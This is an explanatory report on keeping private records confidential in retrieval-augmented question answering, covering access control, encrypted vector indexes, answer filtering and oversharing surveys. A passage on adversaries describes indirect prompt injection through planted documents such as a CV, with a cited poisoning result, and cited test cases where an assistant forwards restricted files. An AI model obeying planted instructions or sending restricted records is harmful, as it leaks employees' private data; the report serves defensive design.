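# Keeping Private Records Confidential in Language-Model Question Answering: Permissions, Encrypted Indexes and Answer Checks

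## The question-answering system and the places where it can leak

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more. A search system finds relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Organisations use RAG so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language about personnel files, patient notes, contracts and other records that no public model was trained on.

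Easier access to records also helps people who should not see them, so designers combine three safeguards. Permissions limit which passages the system can retrieve for each person. An encrypted index lets a server search the store without reading it. Answer checks mask or block sensitive details in the model's answer before the person sees it.

### From document to answer

The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, sets out the steps for the common kind of RAG system in its guidance *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025).

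Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters, which can split an idea between two chunks. A language model can divide the text by meaning instead, but then one more model processes the organisation's records.

An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, so that similar texts have embeddings that are close together. The system stores the embeddings in a vector index, usually with the chunks or links to them.

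When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it to an embedding too, and the search compares this embedding with the stored ones. If the software scales every embedding to length 1, the similarity of a question and a chunk is their dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. With lists of two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 against a chunk at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 against a chunk at (1, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. The squared distance between two such embeddings is 2 minus twice their dot product, so the most similar chunk is also the nearest one. Top-k retrieval returns the k nearest chunks, where k is often a small number.

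The application combines those chunks with the question and the organisation's standing instructions to form the prompt, the full text that the model receives. A prompt has a maximum length, which is one reason to keep k small. The DSK also warns that the search can miss passages that are logically connected but not similar in meaning.

The search ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, regardless of who is asking. A salary letter that matches well will rank high for everyone unless another part of the system excludes it.

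### Why organisations retrieve records instead of training on them

A company could instead fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training on the company's own records. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft point out that training on files from several departments removes the barriers between them. The tuned model can then disclose restricted material to any user, sometimes in paraphrase, even if it has memorised nothing word for word. They propose a strict rule that a user may have access to the model only if that user may read every document used to train it.

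Suppose a company stores 10,000 chunks, and an employee who handles payroll for the Leeds office may read 500 of them. This employee would not be allowed to use a model tuned on all 10,000. A model tuned on only those 500 would be safe, but every colleague who shared it would also need permission to read all 500. A model for the whole staff could be tuned only on chunks that everyone may read. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning works within this limit by looking for sets of documents and people in which every person may read every document. Retrieval avoids the problem because the company can decide whether to allow access to each chunk every time someone asks a question.

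There are other reasons to keep records out of training. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuning raised the rate at which personal data could leak from a model. Records are also much easier to correct and delete with retrieval. As the DSK notes, the system builds a new extended prompt for every question and leaves the model unchanged, so the organisation can update a record, delete it, or disclose it to the person it concerns. *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, from the Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD), adds that other customers of the same model cannot see the records, provided that the operator configures the system correctly and either seals it off or strictly separates its customers.

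Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively and allows shorter, cheaper prompts, and they regard retrieval as a complement to it. For records with mixed permissions, though, the case for retrieval seems strong because it leaves a point at which someone can check access. This helps only if someone actually does the check.

### One question, three safeguards

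Suppose the company runs its own application server, keeps the encryption key, rents its vector index from a cloud host, and pays a different provider to use a general model. While the application builds the index, both it and whoever runs the embedding model have access to all 10,000 chunks in readable form. The application then encrypts the chunks and their embeddings and uploads them, so the index's host holds only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key.

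The payroll employee asks who in the Leeds office is on reduced pay this month, and why. At this point the employee and the application server have the question in readable form.

The application identifies the employee from the login and looks up the 500 permitted chunks. Without this permission safeguard, the search would run over all 10,000. An average of 4.75 of the top five chunks would then be closed to this employee if permissions were unrelated to subject matter. Real permissions follow subject matter, so most payroll questions would match payroll chunks, but a question about the reasons for reduced pay is also close to medical letters and disciplinary files.

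Next the application needs an embedding of the question. If an outside service computes it, the operator of that service can read the question. Designers can easily overlook this leak. *PRAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that encrypts both documents and queries, but its protocol computes the question's embedding with an OpenAI model before encrypting it.

The application now encrypts the question's embedding and sends it to the index's host with the list of permitted chunks. The host searches the ciphertext and returns five encrypted chunks. Ordinary encryption would not allow such a search, so users would have to download large parts of the store and decrypt them locally, as *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) points out. The host cannot read the chunks it returns, but in many designs it can still record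 which encrypted items it returned for each query. This record is called the access pattern. In this design, the host also sees which items the employee may search.

The application server decrypts the five chunks with the company's key, builds the prompt and sends it to the model's provider. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the provider decrypts it on arrival, so the provider's servers hold the question and all five chunks in plain text.

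The model's draft answer names three people and includes one person's diagnosis, which a permitted chunk mentioned. An answer check on the application server detects the diagnosis and replaces it with "medical reasons". The employee receives a desensitised output, an answer from which the system has removed, masked or generalised sensitive details. By then, the model's provider has already processed the diagnosis, and the company's logs may hold the unmasked draft.

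Each question exposes five of the 10,000 chunks to the provider, so a year of questions from the whole staff could expose a large part of the store.

### Where encryption of the index stops

An ordinary language model splits its input into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes on them. Ciphertext would produce meaningless tokens, so the system has to decrypt the retrieved chunks before the model uses them. An encrypted index therefore cannot protect those chunks from whoever runs the model.

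Published designs differ in who decrypts the search results. In *PRAG*, the cloud server searches without a key, and the client decrypts the results and forwards plain text to the language model. In *GoldenRetriever* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), only the model's server has the secret key, and it decrypts the selected documents. The retrieval server keeps the document collection in plain text, because the design aims to hide the question and the choice of documents from that server. Both are designs for "encrypted retrieval", but only *PRAG* would protect the invented company's store from the host of its index. A buyer therefore has to ask what the system encrypts and who holds the key.

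A broader review, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), similarly concludes that current encryption defences mostly protect stored data, which prevents direct theft but leaves data exposed while the system runs.

The methods for keeping a prompt from the model's provider all have serious drawbacks. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for models that customers use as a cloud service. Cryptographic methods can run a model on protected input, but in the first demonstration on a model with 7 billion parameters, each generated token took about five minutes. Secure hardware, which isolates a computation even from the machine's operator (*Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026), is far faster, but customers can neither switch it on nor verify it unless the provider offers it. *From Models to Services* found this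 dependence on the provider in every cryptographic and hardware defence against the provider that it examined.

The company could also run a model on its own machines, so that no outside provider sees the prompts, but it would have to pay for and maintain the system. With an ordinary hosted model, it can only reduce what goes into the prompt, by retrieving fewer chunks or masking details beforehand, and rely on the provider's contractual promises to protect the rest.

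### Five points of leakage

The model's provider is only one place where readable text can leak. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorted leaks by the point in the pipeline where they begin. That point determines what a safeguard can still achieve. Removing names from the source documents is thorough, but it can degrade the embeddings, the search and the answers. Acting later keeps the system more useful, but by then the names have reached more parts of it.

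Dataset leakage concerns the source documents. The Leeds payroll files might sit on a badly secured shared drive, or a manager might write a colleague's home address into a document without realising that the system will index it. According to Bodea and colleagues, most proposed remedies redact personal details so that the system's users cannot see them, and much less work deals with staff who can open source files they should not read. Even harmless documents can contribute personal data. BayLfD reminds public bodies that Word and PDF files regularly carry their authors' names in the file information.

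Data can also leak from the vector database, where weak authentication or a wrong setting can expose embeddings and chunks to unauthorised people. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct text from embeddings (embedding inversion), and BayLfD advises that embeddings of personal data usually still count as personal data. Bodea and colleagues found no mention in the literature of protecting the original chunks that the embeddings correspond to, even though encrypting the embeddings achieves little if the readable chunks are stored beside them.

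A retrieved chunk leaks when the asker isn't allowed to read it but the system passes it to the model. At this stage, the invented company's system has to narrow 10,000 chunks to 500. The review describes retrieval as the last line of defence before the model generates an answer. It also says a malicious technician could adjust the retrieval process so that particular chunks come up.

The answer itself can also leak private information. The model may repeat a detail from a chunk that the employee was allowed to retrieve, such as the diagnosis above, or a detail it learned in training. Cached answers are another risk, because the system may serve one employee's answer to another without checking whether the second employee has permission to see the chunks behind it.

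Prompt leakage, in the review's sense, is the exposure of what users type. If a user asks about the terms of a named person's dismissal, anyone who can read the conversation history or the logs can learn that a dismissal is under way. In a RAG system the exposure can be worse, because a log of the full prompt also contains the retrieved chunks.

### Four adversaries

*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) classifies attackers by how much access they have to the model and how much they already know about the data. Classifying them by which part of the system they can reach is probably more useful for someone choosing safeguards.

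A curious insider has a valid login and asks about things outside their job. This takes no technical skill.

The hosting provider runs the index, the model or both. Cryptographers usually assume the provider is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the system correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles.

An outsider who plants text cannot read the store but can add a document to it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats this insert-only access as the realistic assumption for attacks on a document collection. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that when the store takes in a shared wiki or user uploads, anyone who can edit a page or submit a file has this access. At the invented company, the outsider could be a job applicant whose CV goes into the index. The threat to confidentiality is indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in retrieved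 content as if the user had given them. Zhou and colleagues trace the weakness to the design of current models, which receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them.

Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which planting five malicious texts per target question, in a store of millions of documents, produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. This shows how easily planted text reaches the model, but it is weaker evidence about leaks because the experiment measured false answers. Few defences work at the point of entry. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 42 of 64 attack papers describe attacks that begin by planting content in the store, while only four of 56 defence papers deal mainly with the store's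 integrity.

A database thief copies the stored index, perhaps from a misconfigured server or a lost backup, without ever querying the system.

The table shows how each of the three safeguards applies to these four. Its entries are based on how each safeguard works on its own. Bodea and colleagues looked for experiments that used protections in sequence and found none.

| Adversary | Permissions on retrieval | Encrypted index | Answer checks |
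|---|---|---|---|
| Curious insider | Main defence, if the permissions are right | No help: the system decrypts for any valid login | Partial: catch details they recognise |
| Hosting provider | Limit which chunks reach the model's host | Protects the stored index if the key is elsewhere; does not protect the prompt | No help: the model's host has already processed the text |
| Outsider who plants text | Limit what a hijacked answer can draw on | No help: the system encrypts and retrieves planted text like any other | Partial: miss disguised details |
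| Thief of the database | No help: the thief bypasses the check | Main defence, if it covers the chunks and the key is safe | No help: there is no answer to check |

Answer checks are rated only "partial" because, as Bhatt and colleagues observe, an output filter can miss a secret hidden in innocent-looking words and does not take into account what the eventual recipient is allowed to read.

Permission checks can also miss a leak when an answer is sent to someone else. If the payroll employee asks the system to draft a reply to the job applicant, a check on the employee alone would still admit all 500 chunks, and an instruction hidden in the CV could make the model use any of them in the reply. Bhatt and colleagues propose checking every recipient's permissions before any text reaches the model. Unless the employee expressly consents to sharing more, the model would then receive only the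 chunks that both the employee and the applicant may read, which may well be none.

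## Deciding who may see which record

A permission check can only apply rules that someone has already set. Before the invented company builds its index, it has to choose which records to include and decide who may read each one.

### Which records enter the store

A record that never enters the store cannot leak from it. BayLfD tells public bodies to check each source for personal data before connecting it, to choose and curate sources deliberately, and to anonymise them where necessary. The DSK likewise advises organisations, before they split documents into chunks, to remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need. It also advises against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, because organisations have a duty to inform people about the use of their data. Avoiding such documents also makes it harder for an outsider to plant text.

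The DSK also asks whether creating embeddings still serves the purpose for which the organisation collected the data. The company collected medical letters to work out sick pay, and making them searchable by meaning may well count as a new purpose. When a retention period ends, the company has to delete both the source document and its entries in the index.

To answer the payroll question in the running example, the model needs pay records and perhaps a reason code such as "sick leave", but not medical letters. If the company leaves the letters out, no question can retrieve them, but an HR adviser who handles long-term absence will have to open them by hand. For most companies that is probably worth the inconvenience, since few people need the letters and a leak would do a lot of harm.

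Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, takes a similar view of personnel work in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), its report on a project with the university NTNU. It considers general assistants especially risky in HR because access to the data is hard to manage and the consequences for individuals can be severe. It suggests looking at narrower tools, such as chatbots limited to carefully selected internal sources, before adopting an assistant that can access everything its user can.

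### Roles, attributes and relationships

Careful selection still leaves records that some staff need and others must not see. The most direct way to control who reads them is to attach an access control list (ACL) to each record, naming the users and groups who may read it. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for the US standards institute NIST, that the owner decides in advance who gets access, and that each decision stands until someone revisits it. If nobody does, people accumulate access as they change jobs.

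Most organisations couldn't maintain every list by hand, so they write general rules. Suppose the company has six offices, each with 500 chunks of pay records, and wants the Leeds payroll clerk to read only the 500 from Leeds.

Under role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator defines roles, attaches permissions to them and assigns people to them. A single "payroll clerk" role would give access to all 3,000 pay chunks, so the company needs one role per office. If absence, disciplinary and contract files also need one role per office, the total is 24. If agency staff may see only the current year's records, each role needs a second version, which makes 48. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". They also say that roles are poorly suited to decisions that depend on several factors, such as a person's location and recent training. However, roles are easy to explain and to manage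 centrally, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes them as the typical choice in RAG systems.

Attribute-based access control grants or denies access by comparing properties of the person, the record and the circumstances. The company could write one rule for all six offices that lets a person read a record if they work in payroll, the record concerns pay, the person and the record belong to the same office, and the person has completed this year's data-protection training. Hu and colleagues give the example of a hospital where all nurse practitioners in cardiology may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access once the hospital enters her job and department, and nobody has to edit the rule or the patients' records.

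Someone has to keep the attributes of every person and record correct, because if a pay letter is tagged with the wrong office, the wrong clerk can open it. Hu and colleagues warn that large deployments become complex because they need systems to manage attributes and distribute policies.

Relationship-based access control decides access by following links between people, groups and records. AuthZed, which sells permission software, gives typical rules in *RBAC vs ReBAC*: every member of the finance group may view the budget, and anyone with access to a folder may open the files in it. A paper on Google's Zanzibar system made the approach popular. It works well when access depends on a particular assignment. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an insurance officer may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. Rules based only on her role and department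 could not make this distinction, because both are the same for the two claims. AuthZed also notes that such software can show exactly why it granted a permission, which would help anyone reviewing access later.

However, inherited access also carries over mistakes. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a test case in which HR has temporarily put a staffing spreadsheet with pay guidance in a folder for new starters. Only HR and management may read the spreadsheet. When a user asks the assistant to share everything in the folder with a colleague, the assistant sends the spreadsheet too, because nothing in its title suggests a restriction.

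The differences matter most when something changes:

| Change at the company | Roles | Attributes | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk moves from Leeds to Bristol | Swap one role for another | Update the clerk's office | Move the clerk to the Bristol team |
| The company opens a seventh office | Create a new role for each kind of record | No change to the rule, if staff and records carry the right office | Create a team and link it to the new records |
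| The clerk covers one Bristol case for a colleague | Grant the whole Bristol role, or create a role for one case | Add a case number to the person and the record | Add one link and remove it afterwards |

Organisations can mix the three. Hu and colleagues treat ACLs and roles as special cases of attribute rules, in which the attribute is identity or role. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), a design for controlling document retrieval, requires both a suitable role and a suitable relationship. The invented company could do the same by creating one payroll role and linking each clerk to an office. Attribute rules seem worth the extra work mainly where the HR system already holds accurate data. *Privacy Conductor* argues that an accountable authority should write the policy, since a language model cannot be trusted to decide who should receive a document.

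European data protection law allows people to use personal data only for defined purposes. The DSK says staff who use a RAG system for several purposes need a different role for each, and must have the right one before they ask a question. If the payroll clerk also sits on a hiring panel, the system should not search the applicants' CVs to answer a payroll question, even though the clerk may read them for hiring. An assistant that searches everything its user can open does not separate these purposes.

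### What a chunk inherits from its document

Permissions usually apply to whole documents, but the system retrieves chunks. Each chunk therefore usually inherits its document's access control list (ACL). The indexing software stores a copy of the list, or of the attributes it is based on, with each chunk, so that the search can filter chunks by permission when a question arrives.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this arrangement brittle where policies are complex or change often, because each change affects every chunk. If a handbook has 200 chunks and its ACL names individuals, removing one person means updating 200 copies of the list. Until the software finishes, the old permissions still apply in the index. Naming a group instead avoids much of this, because an administrator only has to remove the person from the group.

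Inheritance works badly when a document mixes passages for different readers. In the running example, the diagnosis got into the prompt because a letter that payroll needed for a pay reduction also gave the medical reason. With one ACL for the whole letter, the company must either hide the pay reduction from payroll or show payroll the diagnosis. A staff handbook with a confidential appendix on salary bands has the same problem.

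The cleanest remedy is to separate the passages before indexing. The DSK recommends checking, while preparing documents, whether splitting them would achieve the separation the law requires. The company has to split them before the software makes chunks, because otherwise one chunk can contain the end of a public passage and the start of a secret one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also considers document-level control too coarse, and describes systems that set permissions for individual fields or remove the details a user may not see.

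Summaries raise the opposite problem, since one text then has several parents. Suppose twelve people may read the Leeds pay list, nine may read the absence report, and only three appear on both ACLs. If all eighteen people could read a summary of the two documents, some would learn about pay and others about absence without permission. As with a fine-tuned model, the safe rule admits only people who may read every source:

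readers(summary) = readers(document 1) ∩ readers(document 2) ∩ …

The symbol ∩ stands for the people who appear on all the lists, so here three people may read the summary. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared by several AI agents, applies this rule whenever an agent writes a record derived from others. When an agent later asks for the derived record, the software checks the record's stored permissions and those of any source it directly refers to.

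Each source added to a summary can only reduce the number of people allowed to read it, sometimes to zero. Bhatt and colleagues faced the same difficulty in choosing documents for fine-tuning, and one of their solutions would also suit summaries. An administrator names the intended readers, and the software then goes through the ACLs once to select the documents that all of them may read. They also observe that in many companies a few groups of people govern access to many documents, so documents may have readers in common more often than it first appears.

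The rule can be too strict. A company-wide total of sick days draws on hundreds of restricted files but may reveal nothing about any one person. In such cases someone with authority over the sources should approve a wider audience for the result.

A system can leak confidential text when it loses track of where the text came from. In another test case from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, a user asks the assistant to read an overview that partners may see, then a confidential internal report, and then to send an outside partner a summary of both. The model has both texts but no information about who may read them. An employee can cause a similar leak by saving an assistant's answer in an open folder. The next time the software indexes that folder, it gives the answer the folder's permissions, and the restrictions on the answer's sources no longer apply to it.

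### Oversharing

All of this assumes that the ACLs reflect what the organisation wants, which they often do not. Permissions that let people read more than anyone intended are called oversharing. A question-answering system that enforces such permissions perfectly will still show people the wrong records.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails, chats and files, is the best-documented case. Microsoft says it shows users only data they have permission to view. This is a meaningful safeguard, but Copilot can still reveal files that were shared too widely. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, lists the main ways this happens: sites shared with the whole company, public links, and group access that no one has reviewed in years. In *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness*, Microsoft calls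 oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

Overly broad access mostly comes from small conveniences. According to Microsoft's guidance for SharePoint, its platform for storing and sharing documents, people do not always check who can open a folder before saving a file there, and some prefer sharing with a large group to choosing individuals. A built-in group called "Everyone except external users" makes it easy to share a file with the entire staff. Sites stay online after their projects end, and people who change departments keep their old group memberships.

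For years, many of these mistakes went unnoticed because searching took so much effort. Someone who wanted to find a misplaced disciplinary file had to suspect that it existed, guess where it was and open folder after folder. A RAG system searches everything the user has permission to read, so it can find a file in a forgotten folder as easily as any other. It can also bring up a file the user wasn't looking for, so a question about next year's staffing could return a draft redundancy list.

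At the University of Oslo, job applicants' CVs and the appointment committee's assessments were open to all university staff. In its breach report to Datatilsynet, the university argued that anyone was less likely to have seen the files because employees would have had to search for them or find them by chance. Datatilsynet accepts that such arguments usually carry some weight, but says the assessment changes when an organisation uses Copilot, which easily brings up material from obscure places. It describes the assistant as a "clone" of the user that has the same access rights but can use them much faster.

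An assistant makes it much more likely that someone will read files that were already open. It doesn't change the permissions, and the Oslo files were a breach even without an assistant, but the harm to the applicants depends on whether someone reads their files. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies had relied on friction to deter overly curious people, whereas AI agents do not get tired or frustrated.

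How often this happens is much less clear. Bargury says his company, Zenity, has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees, but he gives no count, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. Datatilsynet, which has no commercial interest, says that in its experience organisations very commonly store personal data where unauthorised people can reach it. This supports the claim that there is plenty for an assistant to find, but doesn't show how often one finds it.

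### What the 2026 surveys found

Two surveys suggest that many organisations know about the problem but have not fixed it. Both come from companies that sell tools for managing permissions and rely on what respondents said about their own organisations.

In CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* (2026), 66 per cent of respondents had delayed or cancelled a Copilot deployment over concerns that AI could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about IT, security and infrastructure, 86 per cent of them in the United States. The 66 per cent combines delays and cancellations, so it doesn't show how many organisations gave up on Copilot. The findings on access reviews are more useful here. Sixty-three per cent of respondents defer or limit these reviews because they take too long, and 46 per cent struggle to get employees to complete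 them.

CoreView also says that 73 per cent of respondents worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, instead presents 73 per cent as the share of organisations delaying Copilot deployment that gave such concerns as their reason, so it is unclear what the figure measures.

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit survey of 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at British and American organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 76 per cent had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 per cent had first completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing. Forty-one per cent had SharePoint sites open to all staff, 33 per cent had files shared with "Everyone", and 47 per cent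 named content without an owner as a key concern.

In Syskit's survey, 83 per cent of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4 per cent could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour. More than half (55 per cent) would need a day or longer.

CoreView's 66 per cent and Syskit's 76 per cent can both be right, since an organisation may postpone a launch and run a pilot later, and Syskit asked about AI tools in general. With random samples of this size, the main percentages would be uncertain by five or six points either way, but the choice of respondents and questions could affect them more. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls proper permissions "the best and only way" to guarantee a secure deployment, but Syskit sells help with permissions and so has a commercial interest in that claim. The surveys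 are good evidence that reviews are often incomplete, though the exact percentages are only weakly supported.

### Reviewing permissions before launch

A review compares who can open each record with who needs to. Microsoft's guidance begins with the settings that keep causing oversharing. Administrators can hide the "Everyone except external users" group from the sharing menu and make new links work only for named people instead of the whole company. They then look for long-inactive sites and restrict or delete them.

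Finding existing oversharing takes more work. The SharePoint reports that Microsoft described in 2024 covered broad sharing during the previous 28 days, so they would not list a company-wide link created years ago and untouched since. In later guidance, Microsoft recommends scanning the whole collection for content that is widely accessible, unlabelled, or open to more people than its sensitivity justifies, and separately assessing the sites with the most sensitive records. Labels help to set priorities, and Datatilsynet considers them essential, at least for whole documents, if an assistant can reach sensitive personal data. They do not replace correct permissions, as became clear in early 2026 when a code error let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential.

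When the scan finds an exposed site, an administrator can immediately limit it to a chosen group, and Copilot will then show its content only to that group. Less urgent cases go to the site's owner, who is more likely to know who legitimately needs access. Content without an owner is harder to handle because there is nobody to ask. Tightening access can also interrupt the work of people who relied on the broad permissions, so the company should expect complaints and have a quick way to restore access for those who need it.

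Microsoft warns that oversharing returns after a clean-up as people create files, join groups and send links, so it advises periodic reassessment. Its deployment plan continues into an "operate" phase after launch.

A large organisation may be unable to finish even the first review in time. NTNU, with 9,000 employees, concluded that it was not ready to introduce Copilot everywhere, partly because its information was not well enough organised. It chose to start with selected roles, and Datatilsynet recommends the same approach to other organisations. The invented company could start with payroll in Leeds, where someone who knows the office could check the permissions on all 500 chunks by hand.

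## Applying permissions when records are retrieved

Once the company has decided who may read each of its 10,000 chunks, the system has to apply those permissions to every question. It can search only the chunks the person asking may read (pre-filtering), search everything and then discard what that person may not read (post-filtering), or keep a separate index for each role. All three methods can keep restricted chunks away from the model, but they differ in speed, storage, answer quality and how they fail.

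All of them depend on knowing who is asking. Pinecone, a vector database company, distinguishes authentication, which verifies who a user is, from authorisation, which decides what that user may do. The system has to take the user's identity from the login, because anyone can type "I am the payroll manager" into a question. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) adds that authorisation should follow fixed rules in software outside the language model.

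### Filtering before the search

Thoughtworks' *Role-based contextual isolation in RAG* (2026) describes the usual form of pre-filtering. The indexing software tags every chunk with the roles that may read it. When someone asks a question, the search engine checks the tags against that person's login and searches only the chunks that match. For the payroll clerk in Leeds, the filter leaves 500 chunks, and the search returns the five nearest to the question. Neither the model nor its provider receives any of the other 9,500.

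The clerk always gets five results, but they may not be relevant. If only a medical letter answers the question, the search returns the five nearest pay records instead, and the model may write a confident answer from loosely related text. A minimum similarity score reduces this risk by letting the system reply that it found nothing.

With 500 chunks, the search engine can calculate every similarity. Stores with millions of chunks usually use an approximate index such as HNSW, which links each embedding to some of its neighbours so that a search can follow the links towards the question. If a permission filter lets the search visit only permitted chunks, the search can run out of links before it reaches the closest permitted chunks. If the filter lets the search pass through restricted chunks without returning them, the search has to travel further to collect enough results. *Audience-Bound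 Persistent Memory* (2026) cites research showing that filters break such indexes' assumptions about recall, the share of the true nearest chunks that a search finds. People with narrow access are likely to notice these problems most, because the search has to skip more chunks for them.

Chen and Taipalus (2026), in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*, built a small working system from 16,412 medical question-and-answer pairs. Each pair is one chunk and has one of 16 types, such as "symptoms" or "treatment". A separate database lists the types that patients, doctors, researchers and administrators may see. GPT-3.5 identifies which types a user's question concerns, and before searching, the software drops any types the user's role does not allow. A mistake by GPT-3.5 can make the results less relevant, but it can't widen anyone's access, because the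 permitted types come from the database.

On 500 questions, the filter raised the relevance of the retrieved text from 0.89 to 0.95 and the correctness of the answers from 0.49 to 0.56, both on scales from 0 to 1. The gain probably comes from matching text to the type of question rather than from the permissions, since a question about symptoms no longer retrieved text about treatments, whoever asked it.

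There is much less evidence on security. Chen and Taipalus show a handful of example questions and give no leakage rate. In one example from their four-role demonstration, a patient receives an answer about symptoms, although the written policy reserves that type of information for doctors.

### Filtering after the search

OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes post-filtering. The search first finds candidate records without regard to permissions. The application then checks with the permission system whether the person may view each one, and passes only the permitted records to the model. This method is easy to add to an existing search engine, uses current permissions, and can apply rules that are too complicated to store as tags.

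However, the filter may leave very few chunks. If a person may read a share *p* of the chunks, and relevance is independent of permission, then *n* results contain *n* × *p* readable chunks on average. The chance that none are readable is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The payroll clerk is allowed to read 500 of 10,000 chunks, or 5 per cent. Ten results would contain 0.5 readable chunks on average. The chance that none would be readable, leaving the model with no records to work from, is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60 per cent.

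The application can compensate by fetching more candidates. On the same assumptions, it would need 59 for a 95 per cent chance of at least one readable chunk, and 181 for the same chance of at least five. It would need only a few for a director who is allowed to read nearly everything, so it makes sense to fetch candidates in batches until enough pass the permission check.

Payroll staff usually get more permitted records than this, because they mostly ask about payroll. But for the question about reduced pay, medical letters and disciplinary files could fill most of the top ten places.

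Post-filtering keeps restricted text from the model as well as pre-filtering does if the permission check runs immediately after the search. But other components may handle the results before the check. Many systems use a second model to reorder them, sometimes through an outside service, and the search engine may log them. A restricted chunk can leak at either point, even if the filter later removes it.

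*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites an experiment in which searching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1 per cent of queries. This figure measures how often restricted text entered the pipeline, not how often a user read it. A high figure is unsurprising because an unfiltered search over a mix of restricted and unrestricted records will usually retrieve something restricted.

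Liu and colleagues contrast this with checks inside the database. In one study they cite, such checks reduced leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero across 1,000 queries. That is a difference of only about two queries, and even at the original rate, a system would have a reasonable chance of showing no leaks in 1,000. The better argument for early checks is that they leave fewer places where restricted text can leak.

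Some databases combine the two orders. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has row-level security, which hides rows a user may not read. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as post-filtering, because the database first searches the shared vector index and then removes forbidden rows. Liu and colleagues count it as an early check, because the forbidden rows never leave the database. Both descriptions are correct, but for security the check needs to happen before anything leaves the database. The order inside the database still affects speed and the number of results, so a buyer should ask about both.

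### Separate indexes for each role

A company can also build one index per role and send each person's questions only to the indexes for their roles. The Leeds payroll index would hold only the 500 chunks that the Leeds clerk may read. A faulty filter could not reveal a disciplinary file from this index because it contains none. However, sending the clerk's question to the wrong index could expose anything in it.

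When permissions overlap, this design needs more storage and more updates. Suppose the company has 24 roles and a staff handbook of 200 chunks that everyone may read. The handbook would need 4,800 entries instead of 200, and the company would have to make every correction in 24 indexes. It could put the handbook in one shared index, but the system would then have to search two indexes and merge the results. Exceptions are also awkward, because a clerk who covers a single Bristol case needs either an extra index for that case or a filter after all.

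Zhong and colleagues measured storage and speed on a million Wikipedia passages, with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. One index per role took between 3.5 and 7 times the storage of a single shared index. One index for every combination of roles took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

Their system, HoneyBee, is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for each role. It starts with one shared index and repeatedly splits the largest part that serves several roles. At each step it moves the role that is expected to reduce search time the most for the storage added, and it stops when it reaches a storage limit or when further splits no longer help. A table then records which parts to search for each user. One part can still serve several roles, so HoneyBee also filters the results by permission and does not separate records as completely as one index per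 role would.

In Zhong and colleagues' best reported case, HoneyBee answered queries 13.5 times faster than row-level security and used 1.24 times the memory. The benefit depended heavily on how permissions were arranged. When roles formed a tree, as in a company with departments and offices, HoneyBee was six times faster in one test and used 1.4 times the storage. When permissions were assigned at random, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage. When users had up to nine roles each and could read more than a quarter of the documents on average, even a separate index for each role was barely faster than the shared index, because the filter had less to discard.

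These tests used artificial permissions and measured speed, storage and recall, but not leakage. Their results matter most to organisations with very large stores. For 10,000 chunks, any of the designs would be fast enough and use little enough storage, so the invented company can choose mainly on security and answer quality.

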